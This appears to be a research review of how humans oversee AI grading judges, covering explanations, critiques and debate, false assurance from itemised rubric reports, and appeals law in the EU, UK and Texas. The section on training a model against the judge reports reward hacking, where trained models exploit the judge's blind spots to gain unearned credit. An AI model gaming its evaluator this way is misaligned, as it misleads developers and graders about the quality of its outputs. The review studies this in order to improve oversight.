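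| What the student saw | Recovery from AI errors | Agreement with correct AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 27.5% | 62.5% | 48.5% |
| AI answer and AI explanation | 47.5% | 89.2% | 72.5% |
| AI answer and expert explanation | 36.2% | 68.3% | 55.5% |
| AI answer and probabilities | 35.0% | 55.0% | 47.0% |

Recovery means the student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one, which is harder than flagging a problem. Students with AI explanations did better whether the AI's answer was right or wrong, and they were the only group more accurate than the AI itself, which scored 60%.

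Each group had 20 students, and the two recovery rates that matter most here are 38 and 22 successes out of 80. Both rates come from the same four questions, so an unusually revealing explanation for one or two questions could produce much of the gap. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery is significant by itself.

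Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit when 100 other students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. Recovery was lowest with AI explanations, at 16.2%, and highest with probabilities, at 37.5%, although the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer to a visual puzzle and then an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

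### What may reconcile the results

*HoT* (2025) reported a more worrying result for highlighted facts, which are similar to evidence quotes. In its method, a model marks the facts it takes from a question, and the interface colours them in the model's answer. Sixty-three students judged answers to maths and reading questions, and half of the answers were wrong. With the highlights, students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They also accepted more answers, so they judged correct answers more accurately but missed more of the wrong ones.

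The table converts the experiments' results into the share of AI errors that people corrected and the share of correct AI answers that they rejected, which makes the experiments easier to compare. Each cell gives the rate without the aid, then with it.

| Study | Aid | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotes | 61.5% → 64.0% | 28.7% → 20.7% |
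| Jain and colleagues | Label, judgments, reasons and quotes | 61.5% → significantly lower | 28.7% → 14% |
| *HoT* | Highlighted facts | 72.2% → 54.8% | 21.2% → 15.5% |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | AI explanation | 27.5% → 47.5% | 37.5% → 10.8% |

(In the DeepMind study, the people without the aid saw no AI output at all. In the others, they saw the AI's answer.)

Every aid made people less likely to reject a right answer, which alone can make an aid look good where most answers are right. If 95% of answers were correct, the students in the *HoT* study would judge 83% of all answers correctly with highlights and 78% without, even though they missed more errors with highlights. The aids differed in their effect on errors, and only the LSAT explanations raised the correction rate by much.

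One likely reason is that each LSAT question contained the whole argument, so the students had everything they needed to find a bad step in the AI's reasoning. The maths solutions were self-contained too, and the interactive layouts made it easier to compare each step with the problem. By contrast, a reader of a fact-check has to trust the AI's account of the evidence or do more research. For the visual puzzles, the students had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest may have made the explanation harder to use.

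Results with AI raters also suggest that new information matters more than style. Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications in numbered steps, in simpler language or in a more formal style. None of these changes reliably improved $v_{\text{bal}}$, and on school maths problems all three lowered it for every model tested. Pointing out where a maths solution disagreed with the model's other attempts raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, marking claims that a stronger model had judged wrong or unverifiable raised it by 0.026 to 0.086.

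Being self-contained is not enough, however, since the questions in the *HoT* study were also self-contained. A highlight shows where a number came from, but not whether the model used it correctly. Likewise, an evidence quote can be genuine but not enough to establish the verdict.

How much justifications help also depends on how accurate reviewers are without them. The undergraduates who judged competition maths were already right 84% of the time, so justifications could not improve their accuracy much. The LSAT students who saw only the AI's answer were right less than half the time.

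Finally, people probably search harder when they expect to find errors. In the layout experiment, 90% of the solutions contained errors, and in the LSAT study, 40% of the AI's answers were wrong. A reviewer of a good AI judge might see one wrong verdict in twenty and have little reason to keep checking after the first few dozen correct ones. The layout experiment also required students to name the faulty step, so they could not just accept or reject the whole solution. None of these explanations is established, because the studies differ in task, model, participants and measure all at once.

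### Critiques instead of justifications

Unlike a rationale, which supports the judge's verdict, a critique points out faults, and earlier experiments suggest that this can help people notice errors they would have missed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were given model-written critiques. They also found 50% more of the flaws that the researchers had asked writers to hide in deliberately misleading summaries.

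OpenAI extended this approach to computer code with CriticGPT, a model trained to attach comments to quoted passages of an answer. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code, even though the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

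The quotes in these critiques directed people to a possible error, whereas a quote in an itemised report usually directs them to a reason for accepting the verdict. This difference matters most when the AI is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read ChatGPT's explanations of factual claims were right 87% of the time when the explanation was correct, compared with 61% for people with no evidence. When the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell below chance.

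A developer could apply the older method to grading by asking another model to attack every verdict, not only verdicts of absence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests when this might work with AI reviewers. It tested critics on code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. A critic helped a weaker model judge answers only if the critic was better than that model at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the weaker model checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Three of the five pairings met both conditions. In the other two, the weaker model did much less of its own checking after it received a critique. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. No one has tested whether human reviewers respond in the same way.

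### When the reviewer knows less than the judge

One video in the EduPanel study explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narration placed DNA replication in a stage called prophase I, but replication happens earlier, before the division begins. The AI judge flagged the mistake. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation when they scored the video on their own, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

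More reviewers would not have solved this problem. If 12 people each had an independent 44% chance of noticing an error, all of them would miss it about once in a thousand cases. Here they all missed it, probably because they lacked the same piece of knowledge. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the judge may have identified something the experts overlooked, although some may be ordinary disagreements.

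A reviewer in this position may overrule a judge that is right, or accept a confident error because they cannot test it. Lay reviewers would probably make the first mistake on specialist tasks, where they disagree with experts more often than GPT-5 mini does. The planted errors in EduPanel provide little evidence about the second, because the researchers removed those that required outside knowledge.

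In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew less than the AI advising them. Participants chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then either questioned a single AI adviser or read a debate between two AI models defending opposite statements. The single adviser argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with the debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with the single adviser, a change that could easily be due to chance.

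The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final lead over the other group was only about nine points. The single adviser was also a harsher test than a real AI judge, which is usually right and isn't assigned a side. But the judge's rationale also presents only one side, and a reader without the relevant knowledge has little basis for disputing it.

In the DeepMind study's debate format, workers saw two full fact-checks arguing for opposite labels. They were no more accurate than unassisted workers and significantly less accurate than those who saw only search results and quotes. Carro and colleagues used a different format, giving people three rounds of short arguments about a single question. The DeepMind workers had two long, detailed outputs to compare and may have ignored both.

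People who are less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its results by reviewing the cases where it is least confident. In the DeepMind study, the AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several unassisted workers. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the workers also had the AI's search results and quotes.

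The best form of help changed as workers gained experience. In a later round, unassisted workers' average accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, search results and quotes no longer gave a measurable benefit. Showing the workers the full fact-check, with its judgments and confidence scores, made them less accurate than they were without help.

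## How a tidy report can give false assurance

False assurance occurs when a reader's confidence in a grade rises by more than the evidence warrants. This can happen even when the report contains no errors for the reader to miss. Suppose a hospital knows that 90% of a chatbot's replies are sound, and that a perfect itemised report justifies 98% confidence in a reply. A manager who reads such a report and feels certain has raised their confidence by ten percentage points, when the report justifies a rise of only eight.

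### Ten ticks that amount to one test

Suppose one output in ten has a serious flaw. The rubric has ten criteria, only one of them touches the flaw, and on that one the judge misses it 20% of the time. Sound outputs pass every criterion, and flawed outputs always pass the other nine. Of 1,000 outputs, the 900 sound ones all get perfect reports, and so do 20 of the 100 flawed ones. The chance that an output with a perfect report is flawed is therefore

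$$\frac{20}{900 + 20} \approx 2.2\%$$

A perfect report lowers the risk of the flaw from 10% to 2.2%, but the whole reduction comes from the tick for the relevant criterion. The other nine ticks concern other qualities, so a report with only the relevant criterion would justify the same confidence. A reader who took all ten as independent tests for the flaw, each with a 20% chance of missing it, would put the risk at about 1 in 88 million.

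| Coverage of the flaw | Perfect reports per 1,000 outputs | Flawed outputs among them | Risk after a perfect report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Two criteria, with independent misses | 904 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Two criteria, and the judge misses both or neither | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| No criterion | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Ten ticks look like more evidence than one. Few people would calculate their combined weight as if they came from ten independent tests, and nobody seems to have measured how readers combine verdicts. Real rubrics make it easier to mistake the verdicts for independent evidence because their criteria overlap. In *Rubric Dropout*, a study of rubrics used in training, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found it worthwhile to group near-duplicate criteria and treat each group as one. A judge's errors also tend to cluster within a report, so its verdicts on even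 two quite different criteria may be wrong together.

The report has no row for a flaw that no criterion covers, so in the example the risk of such a flaw stays at 10% however accurate the judge is. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a rubric can leave out. They trained a small model on medical prompts with a fairly accurate AI judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before training. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The comparison relies on AI judges, but the same three models gave both results.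 If a reader thinks the rubric is as likely as not to cover a flaw, the risk after a perfect report in the example is 6.3%, and a judge that never missed anything would lower it only to 5.3%.

### Doubt behind a yes or no

A tick looks the same whether the judge's confidence in the verdict is 55% or 99%. Suppose a report has ten "met" verdicts, nine with a 99% chance of being right and one with a 55% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99⁹ × 0.55, or about 50%. The reader can't tell from the ticks which verdict is close to a guess.

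Rao and Callison-Burch list forced judgments under uncertainty among the known failures of AI judges. These judgments do more harm when they lean in one direction. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge Rao and Callison-Burch tested, graded too generously overall on a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. A judge that leans this way probably passes many doubtful cases.

### Length, formality and citations

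A text's appearance can also make readers trust it more. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. In the first round, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on named criteria, such as correctness and depth. In the second, they answered questions about the same kinds of qualities without seeing the criteria's names. In the third, they only reported errors, and the prompts asked about things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education.

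The evaluators tended to prefer answers that were longer or had more references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links didn't work. They also confused the criteria, for example by judging correctness by depth, and sometimes gave a high score alongside a critical comment. When asked about the charter, Gemini correctly said that it didn't exist but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers considered this list speculative and misleading, but none of the three evaluators reported it.

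In a study of three people, Oliveira and colleagues found that the evaluators compressed a detailed set of criteria into a few overall impressions. This suggests that a human grader's separate scores may not be separate judgements, since several could record the same impression. With so few people and no control group, the study can't establish how much length or references raise trust.

The evidence on citations is better. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment run in March 2024 with 303 people. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were taken from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answers.

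Citations raised trust even when they were random, though valid ones raised it more. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and hovering over a number to see the web address counted as a check. Answers with random citations that people had checked received an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking may have removed the trust that random citations added, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. An evidence quote that nobody reads could raise confidence in a verdict in the same way.

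Written reasons can persuade people almost regardless of whether the AI is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong. They wrongly trusted its suggestion 73.3% of the time. Expertise doesn't guarantee protection against this. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings rated their trust in an AI at 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without, and their confidence in their own manual work at 8.4. More trust is a problem only if it exceeds the gain in accuracy, as it apparently did for one participant in the study.

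These effects don't always appear. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, where everyone could read the underlying documents, explanations did not change people's confidence in their decisions or their trust in the system.

### Signing off as a ritual

Someone who approves hundreds of tidy reports may stop reading them, even if they were sceptical at first. Auditors have long faced a similar problem. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, including medical, teaching and environmental audits. The subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, points to the worry that an audit can reassure people by taking place, whether or not it would have found anything wrong.

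Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, explains how such practices survive decades of criticism. An organisation that expects an inspection builds records and controls that an inspector can follow. The staff who produce these records know that the records leave a lot out, but after producing them repeatedly, they come to treat them as facts about the organisation's performance. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents this model as an answer to critics of the original book.

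AI grading could follow the same path. Suppose a university requires a lecturer to approve every itemised report. The software records each approval, and the university states in its annual quality review that a person has reviewed 100% of AI grades. That statement could be true even if the lecturers had opened none of the quotes. The university might then start to favour criteria that lecturers can approve quickly. Power found a similar drift in companies, which gave more attention to easily auditable risks than to difficult and complex ones, according to a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. Rubrics that reward the presence of content and rarely penalise falsehood have the same bias towards what is easy to check.

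Nobody has tested whether Power's account holds for AI grading. Power denies that auditing is inherently harmful, and argues in the 2019 paper that records can reveal a value that an organisation would otherwise neglect. For example, a criterion for conciseness would have exposed some of the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

### Training a model against the judge

A perfect report means less once a developer has trained the model to satisfy the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

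$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Training raises the score by improving quality or by increasing the score's bias. Reward hacking occurs when the bias grows while true quality stays flat or falls.

In the ten-criterion example, the judge catches 80 of the 100 flawed outputs before training and misses 20. Training penalises only the flaws that the judge catches, so suppose those fall from 80 to 8 while the other 20 remain. The outputs are better, but the same judge now misses 20 of 28 flaws, or 71%.

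The problem gets worse if the model also learns to make the kind of flaw that the judge misses. If the number of missed flaws grows from 20 to 100, then 99.2% of outputs get perfect reports, up from 92%, and 10.1% of those outputs are flawed. An output with a perfect report is then about as likely to be flawed as any output was before training.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured such a shift. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and had three leading models grade them again. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. When the training judge was GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. They did only one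 training run per setting, but the pattern with the weak judge also appeared in two larger models.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a multi-part criterion, only implied the required content, or included something merely related to it. The proportions barely changed during training and were almost the same for both judges. The model seems to have exploited weaknesses that the judge had from the start, so a developer could look for them before training.

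Yang and colleagues found the same divergence in another model. On medical prompts, its score from the training judge rose to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% and then fell. A fixed difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two scores, but not why they moved in opposite directions.

Their remedy is to leave a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each training step, so that no single shortcut raises the reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4% under ordinary training, and 30.1% on medical questions, compared with 28.2%. The scores still fell from their peaks, so the remedy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A developer who measured a judge's miss rate before training therefore has to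 measure it again afterwards.

### The defence of itemised reports

A holistic score such as 0.89 can also give false assurance, and it is much harder to dispute because it doesn't show what the judge concluded about each criterion. Each row of an itemised report is a claim that a reader can check against the reply. For example, finding "2.5 ml" in the reply refutes the row "No dosing advice in the reply".

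A careful reader can also use the list of criteria to correct the worst of the overconfidence, by noticing that only one of the ten concerns safety, or that none does. A reader who sees only a score of 10/10 cannot tell whether the risk in the earlier example is 2.2% or 10%.

Separate verdicts also help researchers diagnose a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort the training judges' mistakes into three types because they had 53,447 individual cases of wrongly given credit to examine, each with the dissenting judges' reasons.

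Readers do sometimes treat a weak explanation as a reason to doubt the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checked claims with AI explanations and the evidence side by side. One participant commented, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

Answers without explanations can also mislead people more than answers with them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave groups of 25 high-school graduates answers to science and maths problems too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Of the answers people accepted, 47.3% were wrong when they saw no explanation and 43.9% when they saw an explanation supporting the answer.

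Palod and colleagues nevertheless describe such explanations as persuasive but not informative, because people accepted 66.0% of all answers with them and 57.3% without them. Most of that difference came from correct answers, of which people accepted 75.0% with the explanation and 60.9% without it. For wrong answers, the rates calculated from the published figures were about 57% and 54%, a difference well within chance for groups of this size. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a one-sided explanation makes people worse off than a bare answer.

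The defence depends on somebody trying to refute the relevant verdict. If reviewers with the catch rate and false-alarm rate of the EduPanel experts checked that verdict in all 920 perfect reports, they would flag about 9 of the 20 flawed outputs and 90 of the 900 sound ones. The risk of a flawed output among the unflagged reports would then be 1.4% instead of 2.2%. If they checked any of the other nine verdicts instead, the risk would stay at about 2.2%.

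### Remedies and their evidence

A "cannot assess" verdict lets a judge record doubt, but the total score can hide it. Autorubric can skip such a criterion, score it as zero, give partial credit or count it as a failure, and Rao and Callison-Burch normally skipped it in their own benchmark runs. Suppose the judge answers "cannot assess" on whether the reply to the feverish baby's parent gives a dose without asking the baby's weight, and gets everything else right. Skipping the criterion leaves out the 3-point penalty and gives 8/9, the same total as if the judge had found no such error. Assuming the worst gives 5/9. Publishing both figures would show the reader how much the doubt matters. The option also helps only if judges use it, and in *Cherry-pick Override* they often chose a side although a "conflicting" verdict was available.

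Grading blind, before seeing the report, takes as much work as grading without an AI, so it suits a random sample of outputs better than all of them. The evidence for blind grading is mixed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research on making people think before they accept an AI's advice. This reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept the advice when it is right. The EduPanel experts graded blind and still missed more than half of the planted errors. But unlike a signature on the finished report, a blind grade records what the reviewer thought before the AI could influence them.

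A university could test its sign-off process by planting a few wrong verdicts in live reports, counting how many its reviewers flag, and restoring the correct verdicts before releasing any grades. Estimating a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 planted errors. At one planted error per 20 verdicts, reviewers would have to check about 1,900 verdicts. The planted errors also have to resemble the judge's real mistakes, including verdicts that wrongly mark something as absent, because obvious errors would inflate the catch rate and create more false assurance. Exam organisers already hide scripts with known scores among real ones, but nobody seems to have tested planted errors in the routine review of AI verdicts.

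Another option is to hide the judge's quote until the reviewer has found a passage that settles the criterion. The reviewer then has to open the output instead of approving the verdict out of habit. The evidence for this is indirect. Participants in the citation experiment, who were free to ignore the links, checked them on fewer than one answer in ten, and the students who did well with interactive layouts had to name the faulty step. Finding the passage takes up most of the time that a quote would save, so a reviewer might do it for a few verdicts per report, starting with those that could change the decision. Showing arguments on both sides would take less effort. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw arguments for and against an answer judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer. But people who saw the model's full reasoning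 did equally well, so the benefit may not come from the opposing argument.

Publishing catch rates beside scores addresses false assurance most directly, because readers need to know how much to trust a clean report. Research on the related idea of showing an AI's confidence suggests how much this can help. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones given with the same confidence. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence to justifications did not help AI raters spot errors. A published catch rate would probably have the same limit. Students couldn't use it to identify a wrong verdict, though it could stop examiners from treating a signature as proof.

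A figure such as "Reviewers caught 44% of planted errors" means little without the judge's own error rate, the types of error planted and the date of the last test. A note on what the rubric leaves out would also help.

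## Contesting an automated grade

Students who receive a wrong grade can often spot the mistake faster than a reviewer could, because they know their own work, notice when a rationale overlooks part of it, and have a strong motive to read the report closely. But they have no reason to report mistakes in their favour. Suppose a nursing student had written the reply about the feverish baby as an exam answer. The judge gave it 8 points out of 9, and its one wrong verdict, on the dose, saved the student 3 points, so the student would have no reason to appeal against it.

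### Five kinds of challenge

People who complain about a grade can want quite different things. The table uses the nursing exam, with invented objections.

| Challenge | Example | What an itemised report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for reasons | Why did I lose the point on feeding? | The reason is already there, so the student can decide whether to object |
| Correcting a factual slip | The judge says I gave no fever threshold, but I wrote "38 °C" | Anyone can compare the rationale with the answer |
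| Disputing how the judge applied a criterion | "Paracetamol" is plain enough language for a parent | It shows which word cost the point, but somebody still has to judge |
| Disputing the criterion itself | A good answer need not ask about feeding | It shows the criterion and its weight, but not whether they are reasonable |
| Requesting a fresh human grading | I want a person to read the whole answer | Very little beforehand, but afterwards it shows where the two gradings differ |

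A student can dispute whether their answer meets a criterion or whether the criterion belongs in the rubric, and different people can settle these disputes. A clerk can check whether the answer contains "38 °C", but only the examiner can decide whether feeding belongs in the rubric. A student with only a holistic score can't tell which kind of complaint they have, so every complaint becomes a request to regrade the work.

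An itemised report can also narrow a dispute to the points the judge chose. Suppose a criterion requires an essay to take a counter-argument seriously. The judge marks it "not met" and quotes a sentence on page 2 as dismissing the objection. The student defends that sentence. But the essay's best treatment of the objection is on page 6, which neither has mentioned, and an appeal officer who rereads only page 2 will uphold the verdict. The rubric narrows the dispute too, because if an essay makes an original argument that the rubric's author did not expect, no criterion covers it and the student has no verdict on it to appeal. An appeal form should therefore let students cite any passage of their work and claim a merit that no criterion covers.

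### German examination law

German law deals with most of these challenges separately. Nagl sets out the rules, as of October 2026, for exams that control access to a profession.

Candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for a grade, but not to a justification of every point. In a 2014 case about the tax adviser exam, the Federal Fiscal Court treated a points scheme as an aid that examiners may depart from. An itemised report therefore gives candidates more than the law requires.

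If a candidate raises substantiated objections, the examiners must reconsider the grade themselves and cannot delegate this to another body or send written reasons instead. They must also have read each script personally. Running the AI judge again would meet neither requirement. An itemised report helps at an earlier stage, since a candidate who knows the judge found no statute in the script can point to the page that cites one.

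If the dispute reaches a court, the court fully reviews whether the examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong. It gives the examiner discretion over persuasiveness and structure, and intervenes only if the examiner misread or overlooked part of the script, treated candidates unequally, relied on improper considerations or contradicted themselves. A factual error by the examiner is therefore a much better ground for a lawsuit than a complaint that the argument deserved more credit.

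Invoking the rule that protects defensible answers can mean challenging the criterion itself. A rubric based on one model solution may penalise a candidate who argues consistently for another, even if every verdict applies the rubric correctly. The rule protects only the result, so weak reasoning can still lose points. Nagl found no test of whether AI judges respect this rule.

### EU data protection law and the AI Act

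The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives candidates other rights, some of which depend on how much a person took part in the grading. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them, so candidates can ask for their answers and the comments. An AI judge's verdicts and rationales serve the same purpose as an examiner's comments, so they presumably count as personal data too.

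Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A university can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 by having someone sign the grade. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that a score is itself such a decision if someone else draws strongly on it. Nagl concludes that an examiner who adopts a model's grade as given risks making a solely automated decision, but how much review is enough remains unsettled.

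When a decision is solely automated, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to an explanation. In a February 2025 ruling involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied. An itemised report could supply much of this if code simply adds up the verdicts. It would be insufficient for a system like RULERS, whose final score also depends on essay length.

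Under these rules, a candidate loses the right to this explanation if an examiner seriously reviews the AI's grade, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so a university that uses one must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell candidates that it is used on them. Under Article 86, candidates can demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision. A university might argue that its system isn't high-risk because it only prepares a human evaluation. Nagl thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed for a system that proposes grades, since a proposal shapes the decision.

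Candidates will have to wait for most of this, because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties of providers and users of such systems to 2 December 2027. Nagl lists Article 86 alongside those duties.

### Academic judgement in the UK

UK students who dispute a mark can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, a student ombudsman, but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering complaints about academic judgement. The Office defines this as judgement on matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". It can consider the facts of a case and whether the process was fair.

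In an October 2026 article for Wonkhe, a British website on higher education policy, Jim Dickinson argued that AI marking could weaken this protection (*AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card*). In his view, the protection rests on an expert having looked at the work and formed an opinion. If a model proposes the mark and an academic approves it, the student can ask who or what decided it. That is a question of fact, so the ombudsman can look into it.

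The argument is plausible, but the article cites no case that has tested it. The closest is a 2025 case summary about an MBA student who alleged that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the ombudsman found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than a detection tool's result. If the university had officially used AI, the marker would have had to explain what the model did and what they did afterwards. An academic who read the work and reached an independent view would probably still have the protection.

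Itemised reports might also reduce the protection by separating judgements that need an expert, such as whether an argument is persuasive, from checks that don't, such as whether an essay cites three sources. If a university splits a mark into 20 yes-or-no criteria and anyone can check 15 of them, it will find it harder to claim that disputes about those 15 are matters of academic judgement.

### Rescoring in Texas

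Texas schools have contested automated grades in large numbers. The state's test, STAAR, includes essays and short written answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an automated engine gives every English-language answer its first score. At least 25% of answers then go to human scorers, whose score replaces the engine's. The engine also sends them unusual answers and answers it scored with low confidence.

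This engine learns to imitate human scores from 3,000 human-scored essays, according to The Austin Chronicle, and is not a language-model judge that itemises its evidence. The agency mentions no quotes or reasons for individual scores in its account of the process. Essays can earn up to 3 points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to 2 for language. A parent who disagrees with a score has no verdict to dispute, so the only remedy is to have a human grade the essay afresh.

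Texas schools filed 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on the state's reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). Humans did all the 2026 reviews, after which the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given 58% of those scores and people the other 42%. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributes the rise in requests to superintendents and the media publicizing rescoring.

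Deciding which scores to contest has also become easier. In early 2024, the Texas Education Agency offered districts appointments to view answers that had scored zero, but ruled out any discussion of the scoring or the rubric (*December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses*, 2024). Since spring 2026, district staff have been able to download students' written answers, a change the Texas Education Agency (2025) announced the previous August.

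A request costs $50 if the score does not improve. The district receives the bill and must supply a purchase order number with the request, according to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*. Parents have to file through the district. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the Dallas school district sent in 5,420 tests that year, and 35% of the scores rose. At $50 for each of the others, the district would have owed about $176,000. The principal of Thomas Jefferson High School, where most students come from low-income families, doubted that parents would risk $50 on a rescore. Access to an appeal therefore depends largely on whether the district is willing to pay.

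Of the 59 tests from Thomas Jefferson that Dallas submitted for rescoring, 22 came back with higher scores, and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of them could skip a remedial class, but the results arrived weeks after the school year had ended. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that a problem at the state agency kept Arlington's rescored tests out of the 2025 school ratings. According to the Austin Chronicle, 38 Arlington campuses received higher scores that December, and some schools' ratings rose by a whole letter grade.

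Since the December 2025 tests, Texas has rescored reading-test essays without waiting for a request if the student's total is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). The agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that a new law, House Bill 8, will require automatic hand rescoring of certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year. The one-point rule helps students whose district would not have paid for an appeal, but it does not identify students who narrowly reached a level because of an error in their favour.

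### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

If all 13,300 raised scores came from requests, about 21% of the requests in 2026 succeeded. Districts choose which tests to submit, so this rate doesn't measure how many of the engine's scores were too low. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted in 2025 received higher scores, but this is weak evidence about the third-grade tests that nobody submitted. The overall success rate was 28% in July 2025, when the state was still reviewing requests. The fall to 21% may mean that districts sent in weaker cases as requests tripled.

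Appeals in Texas also find only scores that were too low, because the state does not allow a score to fall. Even when an appeal raises a score, the original may not have been an error. If two equally good human scorers agree on 60% of essays, and the second is otherwise as likely to score higher as lower, the second would raise 20% of randomly chosen essays. That is about the same as the success rate of appeals in Texas.

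The 58% figure also doesn't show that computers graded worse than people, because computers score about three-quarters of the written answers. If that share held for the reading tests in 2026, answers first scored by people were about twice as likely to end up with a higher score. This doesn't prove that computers graded better, because people receive the unusual and borderline answers, and districts may have contested the two groups of answers at different rates.

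San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed on appeal for less than 0.5% of all open-ended answers on the reading tests. Most answers were never appealed, so this figure is not an error rate. Estimating how often the scoring engine disagrees with people would require them to grade a random sample without seeing the engine's scores.

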